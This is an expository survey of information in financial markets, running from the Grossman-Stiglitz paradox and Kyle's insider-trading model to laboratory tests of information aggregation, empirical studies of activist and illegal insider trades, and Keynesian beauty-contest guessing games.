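Prices can move even when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey show that when markets reopen after the signals arrive, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals everything the traders know between them. Each trader could then forget their own signal and lose nothing. They admit that this makes it hard to explain why anyone would gather information they can't profit from, and how that information reaches the price if the people who have it don't use it.

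*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models who pays for information. Traders hold cash and a risky asset that pays $u=\theta+\varepsilon$. Anyone can pay $c$ to learn $\theta$, but nobody can learn $\varepsilon$. Traders who don't pay try to infer $\theta$ from the price. They can't do this perfectly because the asset's supply also varies at random (the model's noise), so a high price may mean either good news or a small supply.

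All traders have the same constant risk aversion $a$, and the random quantities follow normal distributions. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the traders pay, the price reveals only the combination

$$\theta-\frac{a\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}(x-\bar x),$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$, $x$ is the supply per trader and $\bar x$ is its average. As more traders pay, noise matters less, because the informed traders' combined orders respond more strongly to $\theta$. The price then gives away more of what they know, and there is less reason to pay.

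In equilibrium, traders do equally well whether they pay or not. If cash earns no interest, this condition is

$$c=\frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u\mid\text{price})}{\mathrm{Var}(u\mid\theta)}.$$

The right-hand side is the money value of being informed. It depends on how much more uncertain about the payoff a trader is after seeing only the price than after seeing $\theta$. Let $n$ be the variance of $\theta$ divided by the variance of $\varepsilon$. The share of the variance in $\theta$ that the price reveals is then

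$$\rho^2=1-\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}.$$

Suppose $n=1$ and $a=0.1$ per dollar. If information costs 50 cents, the price reveals 89% of it. If it costs a dollar, the price reveals 78%. If it costs more than about \$3.47, nobody buys it and the price reveals nothing.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in this formula. More noise makes the price reveal less of what informed traders know, but that makes information more valuable, so more traders buy it. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, as long as some traders pay and some don't. If the standard deviation of supply doubles, the fraction of traders who pay also doubles, and the price stays as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove this only for their example, and the exact cancellation may well depend on its special assumptions.

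Without any noise, if anyone pays for information, the price reveals $\theta$ exactly, and each informed trader could save the cost by reading $\theta$ from the price. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and somebody will want to buy information if it is cheap enough. So no fraction of informed traders is an equilibrium, a result known as the *Grossman–Stiglitz paradox*.

As noise shrinks, the price stays just as informative, but the fraction of informed traders and the amount of trade both fall towards zero. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that a market with very informative prices will be thin, because its traders hardly disagree. Adding a second security whose payoff also depends on $u$ would generally bring the paradox back, because uninformed traders could use the two prices to solve for the two unknowns, $\theta$ and the supply.

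Prices can therefore be informative only if they leave some profit for the people who gather the information. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

### How information gets into the price

The traders in this model respond to what the price reveals, although the price depends on their orders. To find a rational expectations equilibrium, the modeller looks for a price that is consistent with everyone's response to it, without describing how the market finds that price. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) shows that in some cases no market could find it.

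For example, suppose an asset is worth the same to every trader, and each unit a trader holds lowers the value of the next one by 1. At a price of $p$, sellers supply $p$ units per trader. If everyone knew that the first unit was worth 100, each trader would buy $100-p$ units, and the price would be 50. Under full information, the price is always half the value of the first unit. In the fully revealing rational expectations equilibrium, traders know this rule and use it to work out the value from the price.

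But the orders they would send clear the market at every price. At a price of 50, they infer that the value is 100 and buy 50 units each, which is exactly the supply at that price. At a price of 40, they infer that the value is 80 and buy 40 units each, which is again exactly the supply. Nobody's order depends on their own signal, so the orders could not lead the market to the right price.

The natural remedy is a game in which each trader submits a demand schedule before the price is set, so nobody has to react to a price that their orders haven't yet formed. Traders can still learn from the price by deciding in advance what each possible price would mean. A high price suggests that others have good news, so a sensible schedule cuts purchases less sharply as the price rises than it would if the price carried no information. The exchange then finds the price at which the schedules balance,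 and the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Even so, traders in the example would have no use for their own signals. In Vives's model they do, because each trader's valuation has one part shared with everyone else and another part of its own. For example, when banks bid for cash from a central bank, the cash has a similar resale value for all of them, but each bank has its own need for it. A bank's signal mixes the two. The price reveals the average valuation, but the bank still needs its signal to judge its own need, so it uses the signal and its order carries information. Traders are then willing to pay for signals even without noise traders.

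As valuations become more alike, traders put less weight on their own signals. When the value is almost purely common, the paradox returns unless the first bit of information costs almost nothing. This is a problem for shares, because a share pays the same dividends to whoever holds it.

Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1982), in *Revelation of Information in Strategic Market Games*, object that demand schedules require more calculation than real people could manage. A farmer, for example, brings a crop to market without a plan for every price it might fetch. Their game instead has two rounds of simple orders, like those at Shapley and Shubik's trading posts. Informed traders profit in the first round, and everyone learns from its prices before the second. First-round prices generally reveal all the information when there are very many small traders, though some equilibria leave information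 hidden when there are only a few. The paradox disappears because informed traders can use their information before prices reveal it.

Large traders have another reason to withhold information. Vives notes that in Kyle's 1989 model of demand schedules, prices don't become fully revealing even as noise trading shrinks to zero, because informed traders limit their price impact by trading smaller and smaller amounts.

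### Scattered information in the laboratory

Plott and Sunder (1983; final version 1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested whether a market can pool information that no single trader has. They ran eleven double auctions with students in Chicago, California and Ahmedabad. In each round, one of three states, x, y or z, determined what a security paid. If the state was x, half the traders learned that it wasn't y and the other half that it wasn't z. Together they knew enough to identify the state, but they couldn't talk to one another.

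Suppose a security is equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490, and will in fact pay 50. A trader who knows only that it won't pay 240 would value it at 270, and one who knows only that it won't pay 490 would value it at 145. Naive traders would therefore push the price to 270. Rational traders would notice that nobody was bidding as high as 365, which is what the security would be worth to anyone who knew it wouldn't pay 50. They would conclude that nobody knew this, and the price would fall to 50.

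When there was one security and it paid different traders different dividends, prices didn't pool the traders' information. The naive model predicted prices better than rational expectations did in seven of eight markets. Rational expectations predicted better in all five markets where Plott and Sunder changed the design. In two of these, they replaced the single security with three, each of which paid out in only one state. In the other three, they kept one security but paid every trader the same dividend. By the end of one market with equal dividends, the average prices were 50, 240 and 489, when the true values were 50, 240 and 490.

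The markets with equal dividends also come close to a direct test of the no-trade theorem. The students had no reason to trade except information, and rational expectations predicted no trade, but they traded anyway. In the late rounds this hardly mattered, because at a price equal to the true value neither side gained or lost, and the theorem allows trade that leaves everyone indifferent. But in the fourth round of that same market, the security was worth 50 and sold for 95 on average, so the buyers were making the mistake that the theorem assumes traders don't make.

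Five markets are a small sample. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) repeated them in a preregistered study with 144 students in 20 sessions, which gave four times as much data. They couldn't reproduce the result. Rational expectations did not beat both rival models at predicting prices, who ended up with the securities, or profits, and its average price error was larger than the naive model's. In one of the markets with three securities, the security for state x was worth 230 when that state occurred. By the third round in which it occurred, the security's average price was 215 in the original experiment but 98 in the replication.

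A revised version from 2020, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, tested a new combination of features from the original design and found that prices did pool the information reliably, but it calls this ability fragile. Across these experiments, prices often failed to reveal what the traders collectively knew, even in small markets with simple clues and plenty of repetition. That makes it hard to assume that stock prices fully reveal traders' information, though professional traders with more at stake may do better than students.

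### Noise and disagreement

Billions of shares change hands on American exchanges on an ordinary day. This alone doesn't refute the no-trade theorem, which allows any amount of trade for reasons other than information. Volume also exaggerates how much people want to trade, since one investor's shares may pass through several dealers before they reach another investor. But someone saving for retirement needs to buy a share only once and sell it once, perhaps decades later. Many fund managers research companies and trade because they think the price is wrong. Hedging and cash needs seem unlikely to account for all of the volume, though nobody can check directly, because traders don't have to give their reasons when they place orders.

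*Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) explains trade without noise traders or hedging needs. Each of $N$ traders gets a private signal about an asset's value and considers it more precise than the other traders do. They all know about this disagreement, but none changes their mind because of it. In the terms of Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, they disagree about what the signals mean.

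In the one-period version, each trader submits a demand schedule and allows for price impact. Let $\tau_H$ be the precision that traders attribute to their own signals and $\tau_L$ the precision that they attribute to everybody else's. An equilibrium with trade (among those with straight-line schedules that treat all traders alike) exists only if

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau_H}{\tau_L}}>2+\frac{2}{N-2}.$$

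The left-hand side is the typical error that a trader expects in other people's signals, divided by the error they expect in their own. With three traders it must exceed 4, with ten it must exceed 2.25, and with very many it must be just over 2. So a little overconfidence isn't enough. Below the threshold, each trader wants to hold back more than the others do, and no set of schedules can satisfy all of them. (There is always an equilibrium in which nobody trades.)

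Above the threshold, traders buy if their signals are better than the average of the others' signals and sell if they are worse. Each moves only a fraction of the way towards the holding they would like. This fraction rises with disagreement from zero towards $(N-2)/(N-1)$, the fraction in the earlier demand-schedule game without private information. The price is the average of the traders' valuations. All the traders expect to profit at the others' expense, so some of them must be wrong.

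Noise trading explains trade only when an analyst can identify the noise traders and count their orders separately. Index funds are a good candidate, but other traders can forecast much of what they will do, and orders that everyone expects don't hide informed trading. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, only the unpredictable part of supply hides information, and the modeller chooses its variance. Choosing that variance to match the observed volume describes the volume but doesn't explain it.

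Disagreement explains trading somewhat better, because it gives traders a motive and a threshold for trading. It also partly accounts for noise traders, since each trader in the model thinks the others trade too much on poor information. It doesn't explain where the overconfidence comes from, or why it persists through years of disappointing results. Overconfidence is also difficult to measure, because an analyst's published forecast shows what the analyst expects, but not how accurate they think everyone else's forecasts are.

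Kyle and colleagues also solve a version with a common prior, in which traders have private reasons to value the asset differently. It behaves like the overconfidence model except in how prices respond to the traders' own estimates of value, so volume and price impact alone can't distinguish the two. When overconfident traders trade repeatedly, prices respond too little to those estimates. A trader who thinks a high price is justified may still sell, expecting the others to become less optimistic soon. Price changes then tend to continue in the same direction, a pattern known as momentum. Kyle and colleagues cite studies that find stronger momentum in heavily traded securities, as their model predicts. This is some evidence for disagreement, but it is limited because economists have proposed several other explanations for momentum.

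## How private information enters the price

Someone who buys on good news pushes the price up, which reveals part of the news. Market makers know this and raise the price whenever they see heavy buying, which gives the buyer a reason to hold back. Kyle's 1985 model, probably the clearest success of equilibrium reasoning about markets, solves for how much the informed trader should buy and how far the price should move, given that each depends on the other. The model assumes there are noise traders, since without them nobody would willingly trade with the informed trader.

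### One insider, one auction

An asset's value $v$ is normally distributed with mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. One trader, the insider, knows $v$ and orders $x$ shares. Noise traders order $u$ shares in total, where $u$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$ and is independent of $v$. The insider doesn't see $u$ before ordering. Market makers see only the total order flow, $y=x+u$, and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given $y$. Kyle concedes that this isn't quite a game, because the market makers don't explicitly maximise anything, but two risk-neutral dealers bidding against each other for the order flow would arrive at the same price.

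Suppose the market makers use the rule $p=p_0+\lambda y$. Noise orders average zero, so the insider expects a profit of

$$(v-p_0-\lambda x)\,x.$$

This is highest when $v-p_0-2\lambda x=0$. The insider's best response is therefore

$$x=\beta(v-p_0),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{2\lambda}.$$

Now suppose the insider follows this rule. The market makers have to estimate $v$ from $y=\beta(v-p_0)+u$. With normal distributions the best estimate is a straight line in $y$, and its slope is the covariance of $v$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $y$:

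$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\sigma_v^2}{\beta^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

In equilibrium both conditions hold. Putting $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ into the second gives $\beta^2\sigma_v^2=\sigma_u^2$, and therefore

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}.$$

Let $p_0=100$, $\sigma_v=10$ and $\sigma_u=1{,}000$ shares. Then $\beta=100$ and $\lambda=0.005$. If the asset is worth 110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, expects to pay 105 per share, and expects a profit of 5,000. Buying 500 more or 500 fewer shares would lower the expected profit to 3,750.

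The insider's orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, the same as the noise traders' orders, so the market makers attribute half of any order flow to the insider. If they see net buying of 1,000 shares, they estimate that the insider bought 500, which would mean a value of 105, so they charge 105.

Averaged over all possible values, the insider earns 5,000, the noise traders lose 5,000 and the market makers break even. The price reveals half the variance in $v$, which reduces the market makers' standard deviation from 10 to about 7.1. Twice as much noise trading would halve $\lambda$ and double both the insider's orders and the insider's profit. The price would still reveal half the variance, because the insider's orders would grow in proportion to the noise that hides them.

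### Trading through the day

An insider who can trade many times has to decide how quickly to trade on the news. Kyle divides the day into a series of auctions and lets the gaps between them shrink to zero, keeping the standard deviation of the whole day's noise orders at $\sigma_u$. In the limit, $\lambda$ is constant at $\sigma_v/\sigma_u$, which is 0.01 in the example, twice its value with a single auction. The insider's expected profit also doubles, to 10,000, because an insider who buys in many small parcels pays the final, highest price only on the last of them.

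Information enters the price at a steady rate. Halfway through the day, the market's remaining uncertainty about $v$, measured by its variance, has fallen by half, and by the close the price reflects all of the insider's information. Noise traders cause nearly all the price movement from one moment to the next, but their orders are as likely to push the price up as down. The insider's orders are small but consistently push the price towards $v$.

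Price impact, $\lambda$, must stay constant because the insider would exploit any change in it. If $\lambda$ were going to fall, the insider could make unlimited profit by buying enough to push the price far up, then selling the shares after the fall, when sales would lower the price less. If $\lambda$ were going to rise, the insider would trade on all the private information before the rise, and later prices would reveal nothing new.

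With $\lambda$ constant, though, the insider earns the same from any pace of trading that brings the price to $v$ by the close, as long as the market makers keep expecting the equilibrium pace. The equilibrium pace is the one that makes their $\lambda$ correct. The mixed equilibrium of the block sale worked the same way.

In real markets, price impact varies through the day, and trading tends to be heaviest near the open and the close. In *Uniqueness and Existence of Linear Equilibrium with a Constrained Trader*, Kwon and Choi (2025) list both among the facts that the original model misses. Adding a trader who has to reach a fixed position by the close produces both.

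### Several insiders

If $M$ insiders all know $v$ and there is one auction, each has to allow for the others' orders as well as its own. The same two steps as before give

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v\sqrt M},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt M}{M+1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_u},$$

and the price reveals a fraction $M/(M+1)$ of the variance. With the numbers used above:

| Insiders | Price impact λ | Insiders' total profit | Variance revealed |
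|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.0047 | 4,714 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.0030 | 3,000 | 90% |

Each insider ignores how its orders reduce the others' profits, so together they trade more than would maximize their combined profit, and the price reveals more of their information. But price impact, $\lambda$, falls, because market makers who know there are nine insiders expect a large order flow for any given piece of news and so move the price less for each share. A low $\lambda$ can therefore occur alongside a great deal of informed trading.

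Insiders compete differently if each has only part of the information about an asset's value. Foster and Viswanathan modeled this in 1996, with the value equal to the sum of the insiders' separate pieces of information. In *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, Choi and Larsen (2026) were the first to prove that the model has an equilibrium, for insiders whose information is equally good and equally correlated. They also showed that as auctions become more frequent, the equilibrium approaches one that other economists had already found for continuous trading.

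The continuous equations are simple enough to solve for two insiders who each know one of two independent, equally uncertain parts of the value. After a fraction $t$ of the day, the share of the variance that is still private is $1/(1-\ln(1-t))$.

| Part of the day gone | Still private, one insider who knows everything | Still private, two insiders who know one part each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59% |
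| 90% | 10% | 30% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |

Two insiders who each hold half the information reveal it more slowly than one insider who holds all of it. The market learns the sum of the two halves sooner than it learns each half, so late in the day, if one insider's news was better than the market thinks, the other's was probably worse, and the two trade in opposite directions. Their orders partly cancel, and much of what they know reaches the price only in the last moments of trading.

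### When dealers quote first

Kyle's market makers see the orders before they set the price. In many real markets a dealer posts quotes first, and whoever arrives next decides whether to trade. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled this case, also in 1985.

Suppose a share is worth 0 or 100 with even odds. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one share. One in five knows the value, and the others buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 100, the next trader buys with probability $0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$. If it is worth 0, the probability is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, a purchase raises the chance that the share is worth 100 from 50% to 60%. A dealer who sells at less than 60 will lose money on average, and competition stops the dealer from charging more. By the same reasoning, the dealer will pay 40.

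The dealer has no costs other than its losses to informed traders, and the gap of 20 between the two quotes covers those losses. An uninformed trader loses 10 on average, by paying 60 or accepting 40 for a share worth 50 on average. An informed trader gains 40. There are four uninformed traders for each informed one, so the dealer breaks even. If half the traders were informed, the quotes would be 25 and 75.

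Each trade also changes the next quotes. After one purchase they are 50 and about 69. Every purchase multiplies the odds that the share is worth 100 by 1.5, and every sale divides them by 1.5. If the share is worth 100, the probability assigned to that value passes 95% once purchases outnumber sales by eight, which takes 40 trades on average.

Each informed trader in this model trades once and can't choose the amount, so the best response is simply to buy if the value is above the asking price and sell if it is below the bid. Kyle's insider chooses both how much to trade and when, and so can deliberately slow the flow of information. In both models, market makers charge everybody for the risk of dealing with someone better informed. This charge is the gap between the bid and asking prices in the first model, and the slope of the line relating price to order flow in Kyle's.

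### How much depends on the assumptions

Kyle proved that his model has only one equilibrium in which the insider's trading rule and the price rule are both linear. If either rule is linear, the other must be too, so any other equilibrium would need both to be nonlinear. Kyle suspected that no such equilibrium exists but couldn't prove it. Boulatov, Kyle and Livdan (2012), in *Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Single-Period Kyle'85 Model*, ruled it out for trading rules made up of smooth pieces. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium*, ruled it out for essentially any rule.

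The first step of their proof bounds the noise traders' expected loss. Let $v$ and $u$ be measured in units that give each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $m$ be the price, which is the best estimate of $v$ given the order flow. The expected loss is the average of $um$. Because $m$ is the best estimate, the average of $vm$ equals the average of $m^2$, so $2m-v$ has a variance of 1. The covariance of $u$ with $2m-v$ is twice the expected loss. It can't exceed 1 because both quantities have a variance of 1, so the expected loss is at most 1/2.

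In the example this limit is 5,000, exactly what the noise traders lose in Kyle's equilibrium. No trading rule could make them lose more if the market makers understood it. Monteiro and Tourky then show that every equilibrium must reach the limit, and that only straight-line rules do. This matters for estimating $\lambda$ from data, because if the model had a second equilibrium with a curved price rule, it would make no single prediction about price impact.

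For continuous trading, *A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem* (2025) proves that the equilibrium is unique without assuming it has any special form, but it limits how fast the insider can trade. Kyle's insider trades faster and faster near the close, so under this limit, capping the speed of the usual strategy gives only an approximate equilibrium.

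The normal distributions matter more than the straight lines, which follow from them. If the value can only be 90 or 110, the price must stay between those two numbers however heavy the buying or selling, so the price rule has to flatten at both ends. Monteiro and Tourky cite a proof by Cho and El Karoui that a model with two possible values still has a single equilibrium, with a strongly curved price rule. Kühn and Lorenz allow any finite list of possible values and order sizes. In their model an equilibrium always exists, but the insider generally has to randomise, because an insider who always places the same order on the same news may be easy to recognise from the total order flow. Insiders with better news never buy less, but the price need not rise with the order flow, because a larger total can sometimes be worse news than a smaller one if noise traders are more likely to produce it.

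The players must also agree about how many insiders there are. Suppose there are two, but both insiders and the market makers believe there is only one. Each insider buys 100 shares for every dollar by which the asset is underpriced. Together they push the price to $v$ on average, so neither earns anything. If everyone had known there were two, they could have earned about 2,360 each. The market makers also may not know whether there is any insider today. They would then react mildly to a small imbalance in orders, which noise could easily explain, and more than proportionally to a large one. That price rule isn't a straight line either, and the insider's best response to it would be different.

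### Which securities reveal what traders know

Kyle's conclusion that the price ends up at the true value holds much more generally than his formulas do. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin argued in 1990 that the conclusion depended on choosing the linear equilibrium, and that a market with a large informed trader might have other equilibria in which the information stays hidden. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) replied with a theorem that covers every equilibrium and doesn't require the value to be normally distributed.

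In his main model, several traders share a common prior, and each knows something about which of a finite number of states has occurred. They trade with noise traders and market makers like Kyle's in a series of auctions that become more frequent as the end of trading approaches. Whether the price ends up reflecting everything the traders collectively know depends on the security.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a security pays 100 if they match and 0 if they don't. One trader sees the first coin and another sees the second. Together they know what the security is worth. But each of them values it at 50 whether their own coin shows heads or tails, so neither has a reason to trade, and the price stays at 50. It is common knowledge that this price is wrong. Announcing their valuations wouldn't help, because both would truthfully say 50 every time.

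Ostrovsky calls a security *non-separable* if, under some prior beliefs, its value is uncertain but every trader expects the same value, whatever they have learned. Otherwise the security is *separable*. The price of a separable security converges to the value implied by the traders' pooled information in every equilibrium. For a non-separable security, there is at least one prior and one equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that value.

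The main idea of the proof is to imagine an outsider who knows every trader's strategy and watches the market. The outsider's beliefs must settle as the auctions continue. If they settled while the value was still uncertain, separability would guarantee that some trader expected a different value than the outsider did, and could keep making a profit that didn't shrink towards zero. No trader leaves such a profit untaken in equilibrium, so the beliefs can't settle while the value is still uncertain.

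Many familiar securities are separable, including those that pay out in only one state, those whose value is the sum of the traders' signals, and any security whose value one trader knows. A share in a company with two divisions, each with its own insider, is therefore separable if its value is the sum of the divisions' values. It might not be if the divisions' products are worth something only when they are compatible, which is more like matching coins.

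The trap depends on what traders believe. If everyone knew that one of the coins was biased, the trader who saw the other coin would have a reason to trade. But *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out that traders who start with other beliefs may arrive at the trap after several rounds of learning. It also notes that a security can stop being separable when different people know different things, which matters if traders choose what information to buy. Adding securities can help, and *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) gives an example of two that are each non-separable but reveal everything when they trade together.

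The theorem describes the final price, but allows the price to take nearly all day to get there. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) reviews research on how quickly traders use their information in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. This research found that traders rush to use their signals when the signals are independent given the true answer, like separate measurements of the same thing. If the signals are independent to begin with, like the two insiders' separate parts of the value above, traders wait as long as they can. Ostrovsky also had to use a version of the model with a limited number of order sizes to prove that an equilibrium exists.

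### Trades known to be informed

Economists routinely estimate $\lambda$ from market data and treat a high value as a sign of informed trading. Checking this requires knowing which orders came from informed traders, and usually nobody does. American law makes some of these orders identifiable. An investor who buys more than 5% of a company and wants to influence its management must disclose this on a form called Schedule 13D and list its trades over the previous 60 days. (The filing deadline was ten days in the 2000s; regulators have since shortened it.) These activists count as informed traders because they know their own plans before the market does.

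In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) found that standard measures of price impact were lower on days when activist investors bought. The sample, described in an earlier version of the paper (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012), has 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. Share prices rose about 3% relative to the market in the two days around a filing, so the activists' information was valuable. The activists traded on roughly one day in three, and on those days they accounted for about a quarter of the volume.

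| Average | Days when activists traded | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Return relative to the market | 0.62% | −0.04% |
| Share of the company's stock traded | 2.18% | 0.85% |
| Estimated λ (millionths) | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| Gap between quotes, as a share of the price | 1.09% | 1.26% |

Prices rose when the activists bought, as Kyle's model predicts. But the estimated $\lambda$, which measures how much order flow moves the price, was about a quarter lower than usual on those days. An analyst who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that selling was unusually safe.

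Other samples give similar results. Cornell and Sirri, cited by Collin-Dufresne and Fos, studied a 1982 takeover in which court records identified the illegal insiders, and found that the shares became easier to trade while the insiders were buying. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Chasing Private Information*, examined more than 5,000 trades based on nonpublic information. Prices moved in the direction of the insiders' news, but the gap between buy and sell quotes was narrower when the insiders traded. Ahern (2018), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, collected 410 cases of illegal insider trading, about half of them before mergers. In the simplest tests, $\lambda$ was the only measure of trading costs with a statistically clear link to insider trading, and the link was negative.

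### Do informed traders choose liquid moments?

The usual reply is that informed traders wait for days when trading is cheap. Kyle's formulas are consistent with this. If noise trading doubles for a day and everyone knows it, price impact ($\lambda$) halves and the insider trades twice as much. That day would have more informed trading and less price impact than an ordinary one, even though both sides played best responses on both days.

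Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices*, turn this into a full model in which the amount of noise trading varies randomly over time. The result differs from a series of separate Kyle models, one for each level of noise, because the insider trades less in quiet periods than if the quiet were going to last, hoping for a busier market later, and market makers allow for this when they set prices. When noise trading is heavy, price impact is low and the insider trades most aggressively. Noise traders can even lose more in total at such times, because the insider has many more of their orders to exploit.

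There is some direct evidence of this kind of timing. Activists were more likely to buy on days when volume was high across the whole market, which they can't have caused. Excluding the activists' own purchases, turnover in their target companies was still nearly twice as high on the days they traded. In the weeks before 25 May 2012, the investor Carl Icahn's firm bought about 49 million shares of Chesapeake Energy on only 18 days. On those days the share price moved 38% less for each dollar traded than on the others. Fos adds a second explanation, that activists often placed limit orders and waited for sellers to accept them. This earned them the bid-ask spread, while Kyle's insider always pays for price impact.

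All this makes the evidence compatible with equilibrium, but it also makes equilibrium harder to test. A high $\lambda$ on the days the activists traded would have supported Kyle's original model, and a low one supports the extended version. If the amount of noise trading can vary freely and nobody can observe it, no value of $\lambda$ can be evidence against either model. This defense of equilibrium therefore needs another prediction that could turn out to be false.

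It does make one such prediction, that the negative link should disappear when time is short, because insiders who can't wait have to trade whatever the conditions. Ahern tested this by comparing trades made long before the news became public with trades made shortly before it. When trading was urgent, the link became positive. A gap between the quotes one standard deviation wider than usual went with a 26% higher chance of insider trading, relative to the average, and the result for $\lambda$ was similar. A stricter definition of urgency roughly halved these effects.

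This supports the timing explanation, but the evidence is fragile. Regulators sometimes find insiders by looking for odd market data, so the cases that reach court may overstate the link between insider trading and such data. After allowing for this, Ahern's working paper found only two fully reliable measures, both based on the pattern of orders instead of prices or quotes. The version published in 2020 replaced one of them with a measure based on prices. In both versions, none of the standard measures detected insiders whose information would stay valuable for a long time.

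The evidence is better for the insider's half of the model than for the market makers'. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, in *Becker Meets Kyle*, found that prosecuted insiders adjusted the size and timing of their trades to market conditions and to the value of what they knew, much as Kyle's insider would. The later version, *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2023), adds that these insiders also behaved as if they were weighing the risk of prosecution. That risk gives insiders a second reason to trade in small amounts, so small trades alone don't show that they were allowing for price impact. Nobody has a comparable record of what market makers believed about the orders they received, which one would need to check that their prices were best estimates.

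## Prices that depend on guesses about other traders

The insider in Kyle's model profits because the asset will eventually be worth what the insider knows it to be worth. Someone who has to sell next month can't rely on this, because they need to know next month's price, which depends on what other people will think by then.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argues that it isn't sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. An investor who could hold on for years might buy anyway, but Keynes thought few could. Such investors would need spare resources to sit out the losses, they couldn't safely borrow much, and the committees that employ them would call them rash.

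Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice. To win, a reader has to guess which faces the others will pick. These may not be the faces that the reader, or even most people, would find prettiest, because the other readers are guessing too. Any six faces could therefore win if everyone expected them to.

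Unlike a photograph, a share pays dividends, but these have less influence on its price when each buyer plans to sell to another buyer who also plans to sell. Suppose the value given in a public report is 100, and each trader also has a private estimate that is just as reliable. The true value is 120, and the private estimates average 120. A typical trader averages the report with a private estimate of 120 and values the share at 110. That trader therefore expects other traders' private estimates to average 110 and their valuations, which also take the report into account, to average 105. The same trader expects others to expect an average valuation of 102.50. Each further step of guessing about others' guesses halves the distance to the report's figure, although the typical trader thinks that figure is 10 too low.

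In 2006, Franklin Allen, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modeled a share market in which prices depend on traders' guesses about one another. They found that when traders hold shares for only a short time, public information influences prices too much, even if traders also learn from the price.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists study this kind of reasoning with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than 66.7, and no one has a reason to guess higher than that. If everyone sees this, the average can't be more than 66.7 either, so the target can't be more than 44.4. Another round of reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6. After twelve rounds it is below 1, and if the process never stops, the only guess left is 0.

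Zero is also the only Nash equilibrium. If anyone picked a positive number, the player with the highest number would be above the target and could improve their chances by going lower. The first round of elimination requires only that a player be rational. The second requires the player to believe that the others are rational, and the third requires the player to believe that the others believe this too. Reaching zero requires common knowledge that everyone is rational.

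Economists classify players by their *level of reasoning*, the number of steps they take. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, and such picks average 50. A level-1 player picks 33.3, the best response to level-0 players. A level-2 player picks 22.2, the best response to level-1 players, and a level-3 player picks 14.8.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the two-thirds game with 67 students in four groups, for a prize of about \$13 a round. In the first round the average choice was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the choices were near level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The best guess would have been about 25, so the level-2 players did well, and anyone who had chosen 0 would have lost.

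Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. The groups' median choices fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Nagel found little sign that players were learning to reason further. In every round the most common choice was about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, and choices fell because that average did. About three-quarters of the players who hadn't won adjusted in the direction that would have helped them last time, which requires no theory of the other players.

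Players found the equilibrium much faster when the winning number was four-thirds of the average. From the second round on, the best choice in that version was always 100, and by the fourth round 68% of players chose it. When the winning number is two-thirds of the average, the best choice keeps changing as the other players learn.

Perhaps students with five minutes and a small prize don't think very hard. In *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared three contests that newspapers and a magazine ran for their readers, who had a week or two to answer. The contests drew about 7,900 entries in total.

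| Publication | Prize | Entries | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (Britain) | Two business-class tickets to New York or Chicago | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | About \$800 | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | About \$600 | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

Participants chose lower numbers than in the laboratory, but the most popular choices were again around 33 and 22, along with the equilibrium (0 or 1, depending on the rules). Choices did not cluster at the numbers that four or five steps of reasoning would produce. People who got past the second or third step usually realized that the reasoning led to the equilibrium.

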